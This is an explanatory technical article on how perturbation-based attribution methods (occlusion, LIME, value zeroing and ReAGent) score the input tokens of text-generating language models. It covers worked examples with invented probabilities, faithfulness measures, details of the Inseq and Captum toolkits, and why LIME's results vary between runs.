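# Occlusion, LIME, value zeroing and ReAGent: how perturbation methods score the inputs of text-generating models

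## What does it mean to say that an input token mattered to a generated word?

Perturbation methods estimate how much each piece of an input text contributed to a language model's output. They change either the text or the model's processing of it, measure how the output responds, and give each piece of input a number called its attribution score. Occlusion, LIME, value zeroing and ReAGent are four such methods that apply to models that write text. They can give quite different scores to the same word, partly because of how these models produce words.

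### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design most current language models use. The paper used a shared vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German. A longer word may be split into several tokens. *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023), a paper on software for explaining text generators, gives the example of "Explanation", which can split into "Expl" and "anation".

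Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary to come next. Text generation repeats this step. The software picks one token from the distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence, which is why the process has the name autoregressive. The probability of a whole text is then a product of next-token probabilities:

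$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T)=p(y_1)\prod_{t=2}^{T}p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The target token, *y<sub>t</sub>*, is the token whose prediction we want to explain. The context is the prompt plus any tokens the model generated before *y<sub>t</sub>*.

*Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (Vafa, Blei and colleagues, 2021) includes a prompt that begins "When my flight landed in Japan, I converted my currency and slowly fell asleep." The prompt then describes a bad dream in parentheses, which has no bearing on geography, and breaks off after "I was staying in the capital,". GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, continues with "Tokyo" whether or not the prompt includes the dream.

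Most readers would say that "Japan" and "capital" mattered here and that the dream did not. But "mattered" could mean several things. It could mean that "Tokyo" would have been less probable if "Japan" had been missing, or if "France" had replaced it. It could mean that "Japan" and "capital" would have been enough without the rest. It could also mean that information from the position of "Japan" reached the position where the model predicts "Tokyo". A token can matter in one of these senses but not in another, and much of the difference between the four methods is in which sense their scores measure.

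Text generation also multiplies the number of scores. A classifier that labels a film review as positive or negative makes one prediction, so one score per input token is enough. A generator makes a new prediction for each token it writes, and the context for each prediction includes the tokens already generated. Sarti and colleagues describe the result as a matrix with a score for every input token at every generation step. A 36-token prompt with a 50-token answer produces 3,025 scores (36 for the first generated token, 37 for the second and so on), compared with 36 for a classifier on the same prompt.

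Each generated word needs its own set of scores, because the words that matter change as the text goes on. *Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2024) shows a model completing "To innovate one should" with "think outside the box". The word "innovate" has most of the importance when the model starts the idiom, which it does with a probability of only 0.5. Importance then shifts to the earlier words of the idiom, and the model is close to certain by the time it reaches "box".

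### How information moves between tokens

A transformer keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each token position and updates these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step. The feed-forward step processes each position separately, so information passes from one token to another only in the attention step.

For each token, the attention step computes three further vectors from the current one: a query, a key and a value. The match between token *i*'s query and token *j*'s key sets a weight, and the output for token *i* is the weighted sum of the value vectors:

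$$z_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, and softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one. The sum stops at *i* because a text generator blocks attention to later positions. Models that process a whole sentence at once, such as BERT, don't have this limit. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight of these operations, called heads, in parallel in each attention step and merged the results.

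One token's contribution to another is its value vector multiplied by the attention weight, so a large weight does not guarantee a large contribution. Suppose, with invented figures, that the last position in the Tokyo prompt gives a weight of 0.6 to "the", whose value vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.2 to "Japan", whose value vector has length 2. The two contributions have lengths 0.06 and 0.4. Ranking by attention weight would put "the" first, though "Japan" contributes far more.

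The residual connection is a second route past the attention step. The layer adds *z<sub>i</sub>* to the vector that token *i* already had, instead of replacing it, so the token's own representation is carried forward whatever the attention weights are. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi et al., 2021) compared the size of what a token receives from other tokens with the size of what it keeps of itself, and found the share from other tokens to be considerably below one half. The models studied were masked language models, which fill in blanks and do not write text from left to right, so the balance may differ in a generator. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat the attention weights as a full account of a layer.

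In the Tokyo prompt, information from "Japan" might reach the final position directly in a single layer. It might also pass into the vector at "capital" first and reach the final position several layers later. No single layer's attention weights show that indirect path, which is one reason to intervene in the model and observe how the output changes instead.

### Removing something and measuring the change

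All four methods take something away, run the model again and measure how far the result moves. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) found this principle in 26 existing explanation methods and connected it to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in all but one respect. The paper argues that three choices define any such method: how it removes features of the input, which behaviour of the model it examines and how it summarises the effects. For text, it helps to split the first choice into what to remove and what to put in its place, which makes four choices in total.

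Occlusion, LIME and ReAGent take tokens out of the input. Value zeroing leaves the text unchanged and sets a token's value vector to zero inside an attention layer. Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023) designed it that way in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* because changing an input vector also changes its query and key. The attention weights then differ from those in the original run, which makes it hard to tell which change produced the effect.

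A drop in the probability of "Tokyo" means something slightly different depending on how we remove "Japan" from the input. Deleting the word leaves "When my flight landed in, I converted", which is ungrammatical. A vector of zeros corresponds to no word. Replacing "Japan" with "France" gives a fluent sentence, but adds positive evidence for "Paris". The deleted and zeroed versions are also out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the text the model trained on, so its response to them may be a poor guide to how it handles an ordinary sentence.

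An input token's effect is usually measured by how far the target token's probability falls when the input token is perturbed. If "Tokyo" has a probability of 0.60 after the full prompt and 0.05 without "Japan" (invented figures again), the fall is 0.55. One can also measure the change in the gap between two candidates. Sarti and colleagues give the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", where comparing "barking" with "crying" shows the role of "dog", since both verbs fit the grammar equally well. Comparing "Tokyo" with "Paris" would similarly show the role of "Japan", which favors "Tokyo", while "capital" presumably raises the probability of both. Value zeroing instead compares a token's vector before and after the intervention, without using the probability of "Tokyo". Its scores describe context mixing, the use of information from other tokens to build one token's representation.

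**How many tokens to remove at once.** A context of 36 tokens has 2<sup>36</sup> possible subsets, or nearly 69 billion, which is too many to run the model on each one. Removing one token at a time takes only 36 extra runs, but it can miss tokens that provide the same information. If the prompt had mentioned both Japan and the yen, deleting either one might have changed very little, even if deleting both would have changed the answer. LIME and ReAGent repeatedly remove several tokens together and calculate each token's score from the results.

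| Method | What it removes | What it puts in place | What change it measures | How it combines removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | One input token at a time | A zero vector or a special token | Fall in the target token's probability | No combining: each removal gives one score |
| LIME | Many random sets of input tokens | A neutral stand-in, such as a mask token | The model's prediction on each masked input | Fits a linear surrogate model, whose coefficients are the scores |
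| Value zeroing | One token's value vector in an attention layer | A zero vector | Cosine distance between a token's output vectors before and after | No combining: each removal gives one score, separately in each layer |
| ReAGent | A random 30% of the context, repeatedly | Words that RoBERTa, a masked language model, predicts for the gaps | Fall in the target token's probability | Updates running scores after every round |

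The ReAGent row follows Zhao and Shan (2024), who built the method for text generators. Covert and colleagues stress that the choices are independent of one another, and they created more than 60 new methods by mixing them. The four methods in the table are therefore better read as four of many possible combinations than as rival theories of importance. For instance, one could run occlusion with ReAGent's replacements.

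The Python toolkit Inseq includes all four methods, though its 2023 version had only two of them, occlusion and LIME. In their 2024 paper, Sarti and colleagues list all four as perturbation-based, but Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, groups value zeroing with the attention-based methods.

### When is a score right?

Each of these methods highlights some of the input words, and people easily believe such highlights. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's prediction. People often confuse the two. They give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful,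 the judge may rely on reasons that played no part in the prediction, which Jacovi and Goldberg suggest may be the worst case.

Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People using it would make better decisions, because highlighted content words would signal a correct answer. But the highlights would contain no information about how the model reached that answer. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg rule out both human approval and improved user performance as evidence of faithfulness.

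For the Tokyo prompt, a high score on "Japan" and low scores on the dream are plausible, but whether they are faithful depends on how GPT-2 made its prediction. Vafa and colleagues tested prompts of this type on a GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned to cope with missing words. For each of six methods based on gradients or attention, they added context tokens in order of score until the model predicted the original word. At least 99% of the resulting sets contained the key word ("Japan" in the example), but at most 13% of any method's sets contained no words from the irrelevant sentence. That figure rose to 43% with their own search procedure, which adds whichever token most raises the original word's probability.

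They count the irrelevant words against the methods because the model makes the same prediction without that sentence. That seems a reasonable working rule, but it isn't conclusive, because a model can give the same answer with and without a sentence and still use the sentence when it is there.

A more direct check is to act on the scores and see whether the model responds as they imply. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, proposed two measures that have carried over to text generation. Write *x* for the full context and *r* for its highest-scoring tokens. In their simple forms the measures are:

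$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(y_t\mid x)-p(y_t\mid x\setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=p(y_t\mid x)-p(y_t\mid r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the generated word's probability after removing the high-scoring tokens, so a larger value is better. Sufficiency is the fall after removing all the other tokens, so a smaller value is better. Suppose a method ranks "Japan" and "capital" highest, and the probability of "Tokyo" is 0.60 with the full prompt, 0.04 without those two words and 0.45 with only those two words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.56 and sufficiency is 0.15, which are both fairly good. A method that ranked "dream" and "grandmother" highest would probably score near zero on comprehensiveness and near 0.60 on sufficiency.

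Papers measure sufficiency differently. Zhao and Shan subtract the sufficiency gap from one, so that a higher score is better. Vafa and colleagues use an all-or-nothing version, in which the kept tokens are sufficient if the model's top prediction stays the same.

The two measures can also disagree for good reason when a context contains two pieces of evidence for the same word. Either piece may be sufficient alone, so removing just one may have little effect. The contributions of different tokens are then not independent of each other. Jacovi and Goldberg note that highlighting words by importance assumes this independence, but they do not endorse the assumption. They prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since a method's faithfulness may be acceptable for one model or task and poor for another.

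Both measures also remove tokens, so they have the same problem of what to put in their place. If the test blanks out words in the same way as the method under test, that method probably has an advantage. DeYoung and colleagues offered their measures as a starting point and called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

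## What does occlusion measure when it blanks out one token at a time?

Occlusion is the simplest of the four methods. For text, it amounts to computing comprehensiveness for each token in the context on its own.

### From image patches to film reviews

The method comes from image recognition. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier was identifying the object in a photograph or relying on its surroundings by sliding a grey square across the picture and recording the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the classifier's top label became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the model locates objects, though they illustrate this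 with only three images.

In another of the three images, which shows a car, the strongest feature in the network's top convolutional layer responded to the text on the car, but covering the wheel affected the classification more. So a strong response inside the network was a poor guide to what the output depended on, just as a large attention weight can be in a transformer.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the same idea to language. They erased single dimensions of word vectors, hidden units inside the network and whole words from film reviews. Write *S* for the negative log-probability of a review's correct sentiment label, and *S*<sub>−w</sub> for the same quantity after erasing word *w*. The word's importance is the relative change:

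$$I(w)=\frac{S_{-w}-S}{S}$$

The paper prints the formula with the opposite sign, but this version matches its tables, where useful words have positive scores. Li and colleagues averaged each word's score over all test sentences containing it. "Masterpiece" scored 104 with the most accurate of their three models and 3.3 with the least accurate. They attribute such differences to the better model's gates, which control the flow of information. Some of the gap may also come from dividing by *S*, which is close to zero when a model is confident. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.35 produces a score above 100.

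Some words had negative scores, meaning that the model did better without them. The most extreme was "revelatory", at −0.90, in a negative review that calls a film flat but praises one performance. Erasing the word removed 90% of *S*. If the model had given the correct label a probability of 0.10, for example, the erasure would have raised it to about 0.79. Li and colleagues used these scores to find words that pushed the model toward the wrong label. A text generator usually has no correct label to compare with, so a negative score means only that the token made the model's chosen word less likely.

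### A worked example

For a generated token, the occlusion score of input token *i* is

$$a_i=p(y_t\mid x)-p(y_t\mid x_{i\to b})$$

where *x* is the full context and *x*<sub>i→b</sub> is the same context with a blank *b* in position *i*. Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, give the same formula under the name feature ablation. Captum is an open-source library of explanation methods, and their paper adds tools for language models to it.

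Suppose a model is given "She left Paris for Japan's capital," and continues with "Tokyo", which it gives a probability of 0.50. The figures in this example are invented.

| Blanked token | Probability of "Tokyo" | Occlusion score |
|---|---|---|
| She | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| left | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Paris | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| for | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Japan | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 's | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| capital | 0.25 | 0.25 |
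| , | 0.40 | 0.10 |

"Japan" has the highest score, followed by "capital". "Paris" has a negative score because it is also a possible continuation, and blanking it makes "Tokyo" more likely.

Each score measures exactly how much less probable "Tokyo" becomes when a blank replaces the token at one position and nothing else changes. Both probabilities come directly from the model, with no random sampling and no simpler model fitted to imitate it, so repeating the calculation gives the same scores. Bau Lab lists ablation as "ground truth" in its course notes comparing attribution methods, but also warns that it creates unnatural inputs. The label seems fair for the effect of blanking out a token, but not for the broader matter of how much each token contributed.

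In particular, the scores are not shares of the prediction. Those in the table add up to 0.68, which is more than the 0.50 that the model gave "Tokyo" in the first place. The excess arises because "Japan" and "capital" work together. Suppose that blanking both leaves "Tokyo" with a probability of 0.01, a fall of 0.49. Their separate scores add up to 0.73. In general, for two tokens *i* and *j*,

$$a_i+a_j=a_{\{i,j\}}+\left(p-p_{-i}-p_{-j}+p_{-ij}\right)$$

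Here *a*<sub>{i,j}</sub> is the fall in probability from blanking both tokens, *p* is the original probability, and the subscripts with minus signs show which tokens are blank. The expression in parentheses is the part of the effect that needs both tokens to be present. In the example it is 0.50 − 0.02 − 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.24. Blanking either token removes this effect, so each token's score includes all of it and the sum counts it twice. Redundant tokens cause the opposite error, because each can look unimportant while the other is still there.

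Shapley values, which Miglani and colleagues describe as a way to divide a payout fairly among the players of a game, do produce shares. If these were the only two tokens being scored, each would get half of their joint effect. "Japan" would score 0.36 and "capital" 0.13, which add up to 0.49. However, neither score would be the result of a single removal.

Treating occlusion scores as a full account of the prediction therefore assumes that tokens can be judged singly, which is strictly true only if each token adds a fixed amount to the probability, whatever the other tokens are. Li and colleagues also removed words together, looking for the smallest set whose removal would change a hotel review's predicted rating. Trying every combination would have taken too long, so they trained a second model by reinforcement learning to choose which words to remove.

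Occlusion also assumes that the blank carries no information, but the blank still occupies a position in the sequence, and the attention layers still read from it. If the blank itself lowered the probability of "Tokyo" by 0.10 wherever it appeared, even an irrelevant word like "She" would score about 0.10.

### What Inseq does

Inseq's occlusion code is a thin wrapper around Captum's general occlusion class. Captum replaces a rectangular region of the input with a reference value, called a baseline, and computes the difference in output. Rectangles suit images, but they also work for text, where the input is a grid with one row per token and one column for each number in the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token before the first layer. Inseq's default rectangle is one row high and covers every column, so it blanks one whole token. A narrower rectangle would blank only part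 of a token's vector, as Li and colleagues did in their experiments on single dimensions.

Inseq's default blank is the tokenizer's unknown-word token rather than a zero vector. When preparing the input, Inseq builds a parallel sequence of baseline tokens, with the unknown-word token in every position except those holding an end-of-sequence token. If the tokenizer has no unknown-word token, Inseq uses the padding token, and if the model and tokenizer lack that too, it uses the end-of-sequence token.

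For GPT-2, the default replacement is the end-of-text marker, because the Hugging Face library, whose model code Inseq builds on, uses that marker as GPT-2's unknown-word token by default. Hugging Face's documentation also gives the beginning and end of a text the same token number, 50256. Blanking "Japan" therefore places an end-of-text marker in the middle of the sentence. A model that has learned what the marker means may treat "'s capital," as the start of a new text and discount "She left Paris for". The score for "Japan" would then include some of the effect of losing those words too. A position that already holds the marker always scores zero, because the replacement is identical.

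When a user asked about this baseline on GitHub, an Inseq developer replied that the toolkit did not support custom baselines and suggested editing a line of the source code to try a zero vector. That line holds token IDs, however, so putting a zero there appears to select the first token in the vocabulary rather than a vector of zeros.

After Captum returns the differences, Inseq takes their absolute values. In the invented example, this changes the score of "Paris" from −0.30 to 0.30. "Paris" then ranks second, above "capital" at 0.25, although "capital" made "Tokyo" more likely and "Paris" made it less likely. A reader of the heat map would probably conclude that "Paris" also made "Tokyo" more likely.

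The problem gets worse when the target token had a low probability, as can happen when the software picks tokens at random from the model's distribution. A token that supports the target can't score more than the target's original probability, because the probability can't fall below zero. If the model gave the target a probability of 0.05, the highest possible score is 0.05, while a token that works against the target could score as low as −0.95. If the ranking ignores signs, the top tokens might be mostly those that favored some other output.

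Taking absolute values hides whether a token made an output more or less likely. Miglani and colleagues gave a language model a prompt about Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, and examined how parts of the prompt affected his predicted hobbies. The name "Dave" scored 0.47 for golfing and −0.45 for cooking, which they present as a potentially biased association. With absolute values, the name would appear to matter about equally for both hobbies, and readers couldn't tell that it made golfing more likely and cooking less likely. These were Shapley values, but occlusion scores would lose the same information. Captum's occlusion returns signed differences, so a user who needs the direction of an effect can call it directly or remove the absolute-value step from Inseq's code.

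### Words that span several tokens

Blanking one token can remove only part of a word. Miglani and colleagues note that a tokenizer can split "spending" into "sp" and "ending". Blanking the first piece leaves "ending", a different word, and blanking the second leaves a fragment from which the model might still guess the original. Suppose the target's probability falls by 0.05 without "sp", by 0.10 without "ending" and by 0.50 without both. The separate scores would make "spending" seem unimportant even though the prediction depends heavily on it.

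A wider window can blank both pieces together. Captum moves the window along the input, and where windows overlap, it averages the differences for each token they share. Take the four tokens "kept", "sp", "ending" and "money", with a window of two tokens that moves one token at a time:

| Window | Fall in probability |
|---|---|
| kept + sp | 0.05 |
| sp + ending | 0.50 |
| ending + money | 0.10 |

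"Sp" belongs to the top two windows and scores (0.05 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.275, while "ending" scores 0.30. Both scores are much closer to the effect of the whole word. But "kept" and "money" now score 0.05 and 0.10 because each shared a window with a piece of "spending", even though in this example blanking either of them alone would change nothing. A fixed-width window also ignores word boundaries, so a width that suits "spending" will be wrong for a word of one token or four.

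Captum's language-model tools handle this better by letting the user define the units. A unit can be a word, a phrase or a sentence, which Captum blanks out as a whole and gives one score. Miglani and colleagues treat "Palm Coast" as a single unit because replacing only "Palm" would probably produce the name of a city that does not exist. They also suggest grouping closely related units, such as a city and its state.

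Inseq has a function for split words too, which combines the scores of a word's pieces after attribution. Its tutorial *Attributing Multilingual MT Models* demonstrates this on a translation model. Combining the scores makes the output easier to read, but it can't recover the effect of removing the whole word. For "spending", the pieces' scores add up to 0.15, while removing the whole word gives 0.50.

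### Probability, log-probability or logit

The formula above uses the fall in the target token's probability, which is also the default in Inseq. Captum's tools use log-probability when the user supplies a target text. A fall in log-probability depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, not the difference. Going from 0.50 to 0.25 and going from 0.02 to 0.01 both reduce the natural logarithm by 0.69, even though the probability falls by 0.25 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

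For a single target token, probability and log-probability scores rank the inputs the same way as long as they keep their signs. Every score starts from the same original probability, and both measures rise as the probability after blanking falls. The rankings can differ if the scores are absolute values. In the Tokyo example, "Paris" scores higher than "capital" on probability (0.30 to 0.25) but lower on log-probability (0.47 to 0.69), because halving a probability is a larger proportional change than raising it from 0.50 to 0.80.

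Choosing probability or log-probability can also change the ranking when a user adds up scores over several generated tokens, even if the scores keep their signs. Suppose that blanking input token A lowers the first generated token's probability from 0.90 to 0.50, and blanking B lowers the second's from 0.10 to 0.01, with no other effects. A scores higher on probability (0.40 against 0.09), but B scores higher on log-probability (2.30 against 0.59). Log-probability seems the better choice because the log-probabilities of successive tokens add up to the log-probability of the whole text, whereas a sum of probability drops has no such meaning.

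A third option is the logit, the raw score that the model gives each token before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Unlike a probability, one token's logit does not take account of its competitors. To see the effect, suppose that "Tokyo" and "Paris" are the only two possible continuations:

| Context | Logit of "Tokyo" | Logit of "Paris" | Probability of "Tokyo" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.50 |
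| "Japan" blanked | 2.0 | 5.9 | 0.02 |
| "capital" blanked | 1.0 | 2.1 | 0.25 |

The logit of "Tokyo" falls by 3.0 when "capital" is blanked and by 2.0 when "Japan" is blanked, so "capital" ranks as more important by this measure. Probability gives the opposite order. Blanking "capital" lowers the logits of both cities, and much of that change cancels out in the softmax. Adding the same number to every logit would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so a fall in one logit does not by itself mean that the prediction has changed. Subtracting the other city's logit from that of "Tokyo" avoids this problem. The difference falls by 3.9 without "Japan" and by 1.1 without "capital", so "Japan" ranks first, as it does with probability.

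## How does LIME turn many masked inputs into one score per token?

Occlusion removes one token at a time, whereas LIME removes tokens in many random combinations and calculates all the scores together from the results. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", to explain any classifier without access to the model's internals.

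One example in the LIME paper is a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. In LIME's explanation of one post, the most influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. This problem would not have been visible from the accuracy figure alone. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

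### The algorithm

For a text with *d* words, LIME works as follows:

1. It describes each masked version of the text by a vector *z* of *d* zeros and ones, where one means that a word stays and zero means that it goes. The original text is all ones.
2. It draws *N* such vectors at random.
3. It runs the model on each masked text and records the output.
4. It gives each masked text a weight, which is larger if the text is closer to the original.
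5. It fits a linear surrogate model that predicts the output from the zeros and ones. The coefficients are the attribution scores.

The fit minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi(z_i)\,\bigl(f(x_{z_i})-g(z_i)\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad g(z)=w_0+\sum_{j=1}^{d}w_j z_j,\qquad \pi(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,x_z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here *x<sub>z</sub>* is the masked text and *f* is the model output we want to explain, such as the probability of one class. The surrogate is *g*, the score of word *j* is *w<sub>j</sub>*, and *w*<sub>0</sub> is the surrogate's prediction when no words are left. The distance between the masked text and the original is *D*, and the kernel width *σ* sets how quickly the weight *π* falls as *D* grows.

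The last term, Ω, keeps the explanation short. Ribeiro and colleagues allow at most *K* words to have non-zero scores. They choose the words with the lasso, a form of regression that shrinks weak coefficients to exactly zero, and then refit the coefficients of the chosen words by ordinary least squares.

*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes the defaults of the public software. For each of 5,000 masked texts, the software draws the number of distinct words to remove uniformly from 1 to *d*, then picks the words. It deletes every occurrence of those words without leaving blanks. The final fit is a ridge regression, which adds the sum of the squared coefficients to the loss and so shrinks them toward zero. For a text generator, it makes more sense to give each position its own entry in *z*, since the same word can matter in one place and not in another.

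### A fit with three words

In the earlier prompt, "She left Paris for Japan's capital,", we mask only "Paris", "Japan" and "capital". Three words can be masked in eight ways, so we can run them all instead of sampling. The probabilities are again invented.

| Words kept | Probability of "Tokyo" | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, Japan, capital | 0.50 | 0.515 |
| Japan, capital | 0.80 | 0.620 |
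| Paris, capital | 0.02 | 0.060 |
| Paris, Japan | 0.25 | 0.330 |
| capital | 0.04 | 0.165 |
| Japan | 0.35 | 0.435 |
| Paris | 0.01 | −0.125 |
| none | 0.01 | −0.020 |

With equal weights and no penalty, each coefficient is the average output with the word minus the average output without it. For "Japan" this is 0.475 − 0.020 = 0.455. "Capital" scores 0.185 and "Paris" scores −0.105, and the intercept is −0.020.

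The score for "Japan" is also the average of four effects. Adding "Japan" raises the probability of "Tokyo" by 0.48 when both other words are present, by 0.76 when only "capital" is, by 0.24 when only "Paris" is, and by 0.34 when neither is. Occlusion measures only the first of these. For "Paris" the effects are −0.30 when both other words are present, −0.02 when only "capital" is, −0.10 when only "Japan" is, and 0 when neither is. Its LIME score is about a third of its occlusion score, mainly because adding "Paris" hardly lowers the probability of "Tokyo" when "Japan" is absent.

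The surrogate accounts for 86% of the variance in the eight probabilities, but it predicts a negative probability when only "Paris" is left and misses the highest probability by 0.18. A sum of separate effects can't represent two words that work together. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear explanation may be unfaithful if the model is highly non-linear even near the input, and they suggest showing users how well the surrogate fits. That seems worth doing routinely, since the coefficients alone don't show how good the fit is.

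Limiting the number of words can leave out evidence against the output. With *K* = 2, LIME would keep "Japan" and "capital" and drop "Paris", the only one of the three that counts against "Tokyo".

### How local is a local explanation?

The scores depend on how many other words are missing when LIME measures a word's effect. This is easy to see by refitting the same eight probabilities under different settings:

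| Word | Occlusion | LIME, each word masked 30% of the time | LIME, each word masked half the time | LIME, half the time, with the default text kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 0.480 | 0.476 | 0.455 | 0.488 |
| capital | 0.250 | 0.222 | 0.185 | 0.238 |
| Paris | −0.300 | −0.172 | −0.105 | −0.187 |

Ranking the words by the size of their scores puts "Paris" second with occlusion and last with all three versions of LIME.

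The default kernel for text uses cosine distance, which here depends only on the share of words removed. For *s* removed words out of *d*, Mardaoui and Garreau write the weight as

$$\pi=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\bigl(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\bigr)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

where *ν* is the kernel width, which they call the bandwidth, with a default of 0.25. A text that has lost half its words still has a weight of 0.50, and the weight only falls to about 0.02 when 90% of the words are gone. Since the average masked text has lost about half its words, a "local" explanation of a paragraph rests largely on texts that few people would call similar to it.

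Narrowing the kernel brings LIME closer to occlusion. In the limit, the fit depends only on the original text and the *d* texts that are each missing one word. If the sample includes all of these texts and the fit has no penalty, the surrogate's *d* + 1 coefficients fit the *d* + 1 results exactly, and each word's coefficient equals its occlusion score. The kernel width therefore determines how much a score reflects a word's effect in the intact text rather than its average effect in damaged versions.

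Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width, and they show that the choice can reverse a score's sign. In one of their examples, the word "came" has a negative score at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, found something similar in the version of LIME for tables of numbers. They used it to explain the function 10*x*<sub>1</sub> − 10*x*<sub>2</sub>, which depends equally strongly on both features. With a bandwidth of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, and with a bandwidth of 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation. This happens partly because the tabular version sorts numbers into bins. The text version doesn't, so this exact failure may not occur with text.

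### What the coefficients converge to

Mardaoui and Garreau proved that as *N* grows, the coefficients settle on fixed values that depend only on the model, the text and the settings. With a wide kernel and a long text, the value for word *j* is roughly proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}[f\mid j\text{ kept}]-\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k\neq j}\mathbb{E}[f\mid k\text{ kept}]$$

This is the average output over masked texts that keep word *j*, minus the typical average for texts that keep some other word.

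They also proved that the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of the two explanations, which makes simple cases easy to work out. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if two words are both present. In a long text with a wide kernel, their formulas give each word a score of about 0.5. If either word is enough, the model is the sum of two single-word models minus the model that needs both, so each word again scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Occlusion would give both words a score of 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. LIME avoids the double counting in the first case and detects the redundant evidence in the second, but it gives the same scores for two models that behave differently.

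Mardaoui and Garreau checked the theory on a Yelp review with 35 distinct words, using a rule that outputs 1 if the review contains either "food" or both "about" and "everything". Over 100 runs with default settings, LIME's scores clustered around the predicted values. "Food" had the highest score, the other two words had smaller positive scores, and the remaining words scored near zero. For a linear model, a word's score was about 1.36 times the product of its coefficient in the model and its TF-IDF value, a measure of how frequent the word is in the text and how rare it is elsewhere.

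These results are reassuring about LIME itself, but they only cover models whose output depends on which words occur and how often. A transformer's output also depends on word order, and deleting a word can change the role of the words around it. The argument for convergence probably carries over to transformers, since it relies mainly on the output being bounded, but the guarantee that the right words get the large scores does not. Even for tables of numbers, Garreau and von Luxburg's follow-up, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), found misleading artifacts when the model divides its inputs into regions, as decision trees do.

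The theory also gives a number of samples sufficient for convergence, but it is far too large to use. It grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and with *e*<sup>10/ν²</sup>, a factor that exceeds 10<sup>69</sup> at the default bandwidth. In the experiments, 5,000 samples were enough, and a review with more distinct words made no visible difference to the match. The bound is therefore a poor guide to how many samples to draw, although the coefficients did spread out more at a narrow bandwidth of 0.05, which is consistent with the bound.

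### Why two runs can disagree

LIME's scores vary between runs because its masks are random, while occlusion gives the same scores every time. Ignoring the penalty, any sufficiently varied set of masks would produce the same coefficients if the model were exactly linear. The variation therefore comes from model behavior that the linear surrogate can't fit.

In the three-word example, the surrogate's errors have a standard deviation of about 0.10. With random masks and equal weights, the standard error of each score would be about 0.20/√*N*, which is 0.029 for 50 masks and 0.003 for 5,000. Fifty masks would be enough to rank "Japan" above "capital", but not to rank two words whose scores differ by 0.02. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs of the model.

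Mardaoui and Garreau saw the same pattern on a Yelp review, where the scores varied widely between runs with 50 masked texts and much less with 8,000. Longer documents can need far more masked texts. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) applied LIME to pathology reports of up to 3,000 tokens. With 5,000 masked texts per report, the explanations changed from run to run. Repeatable explanations needed about 50,000, which raised the computing time from a few seconds to a few minutes per report.

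The kernel can make the instability worse. Ribeiro and colleagues expected weighting the samples by proximity to make LIME fairly robust to sampling noise, but *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) found the opposite for images. The study used LIME to explain a classifier's predictions on 100 photographs, with ten random seeds each, and compared the 20 highest-scoring regions from each run. With the default kernel width and over 2,000 samples, the average Jaccard index between runs (shared regions divided by all regions in either list) was about 0.4, which means two runs shared about 11 of their top 20 regions. Removing the weights made the results more stable.

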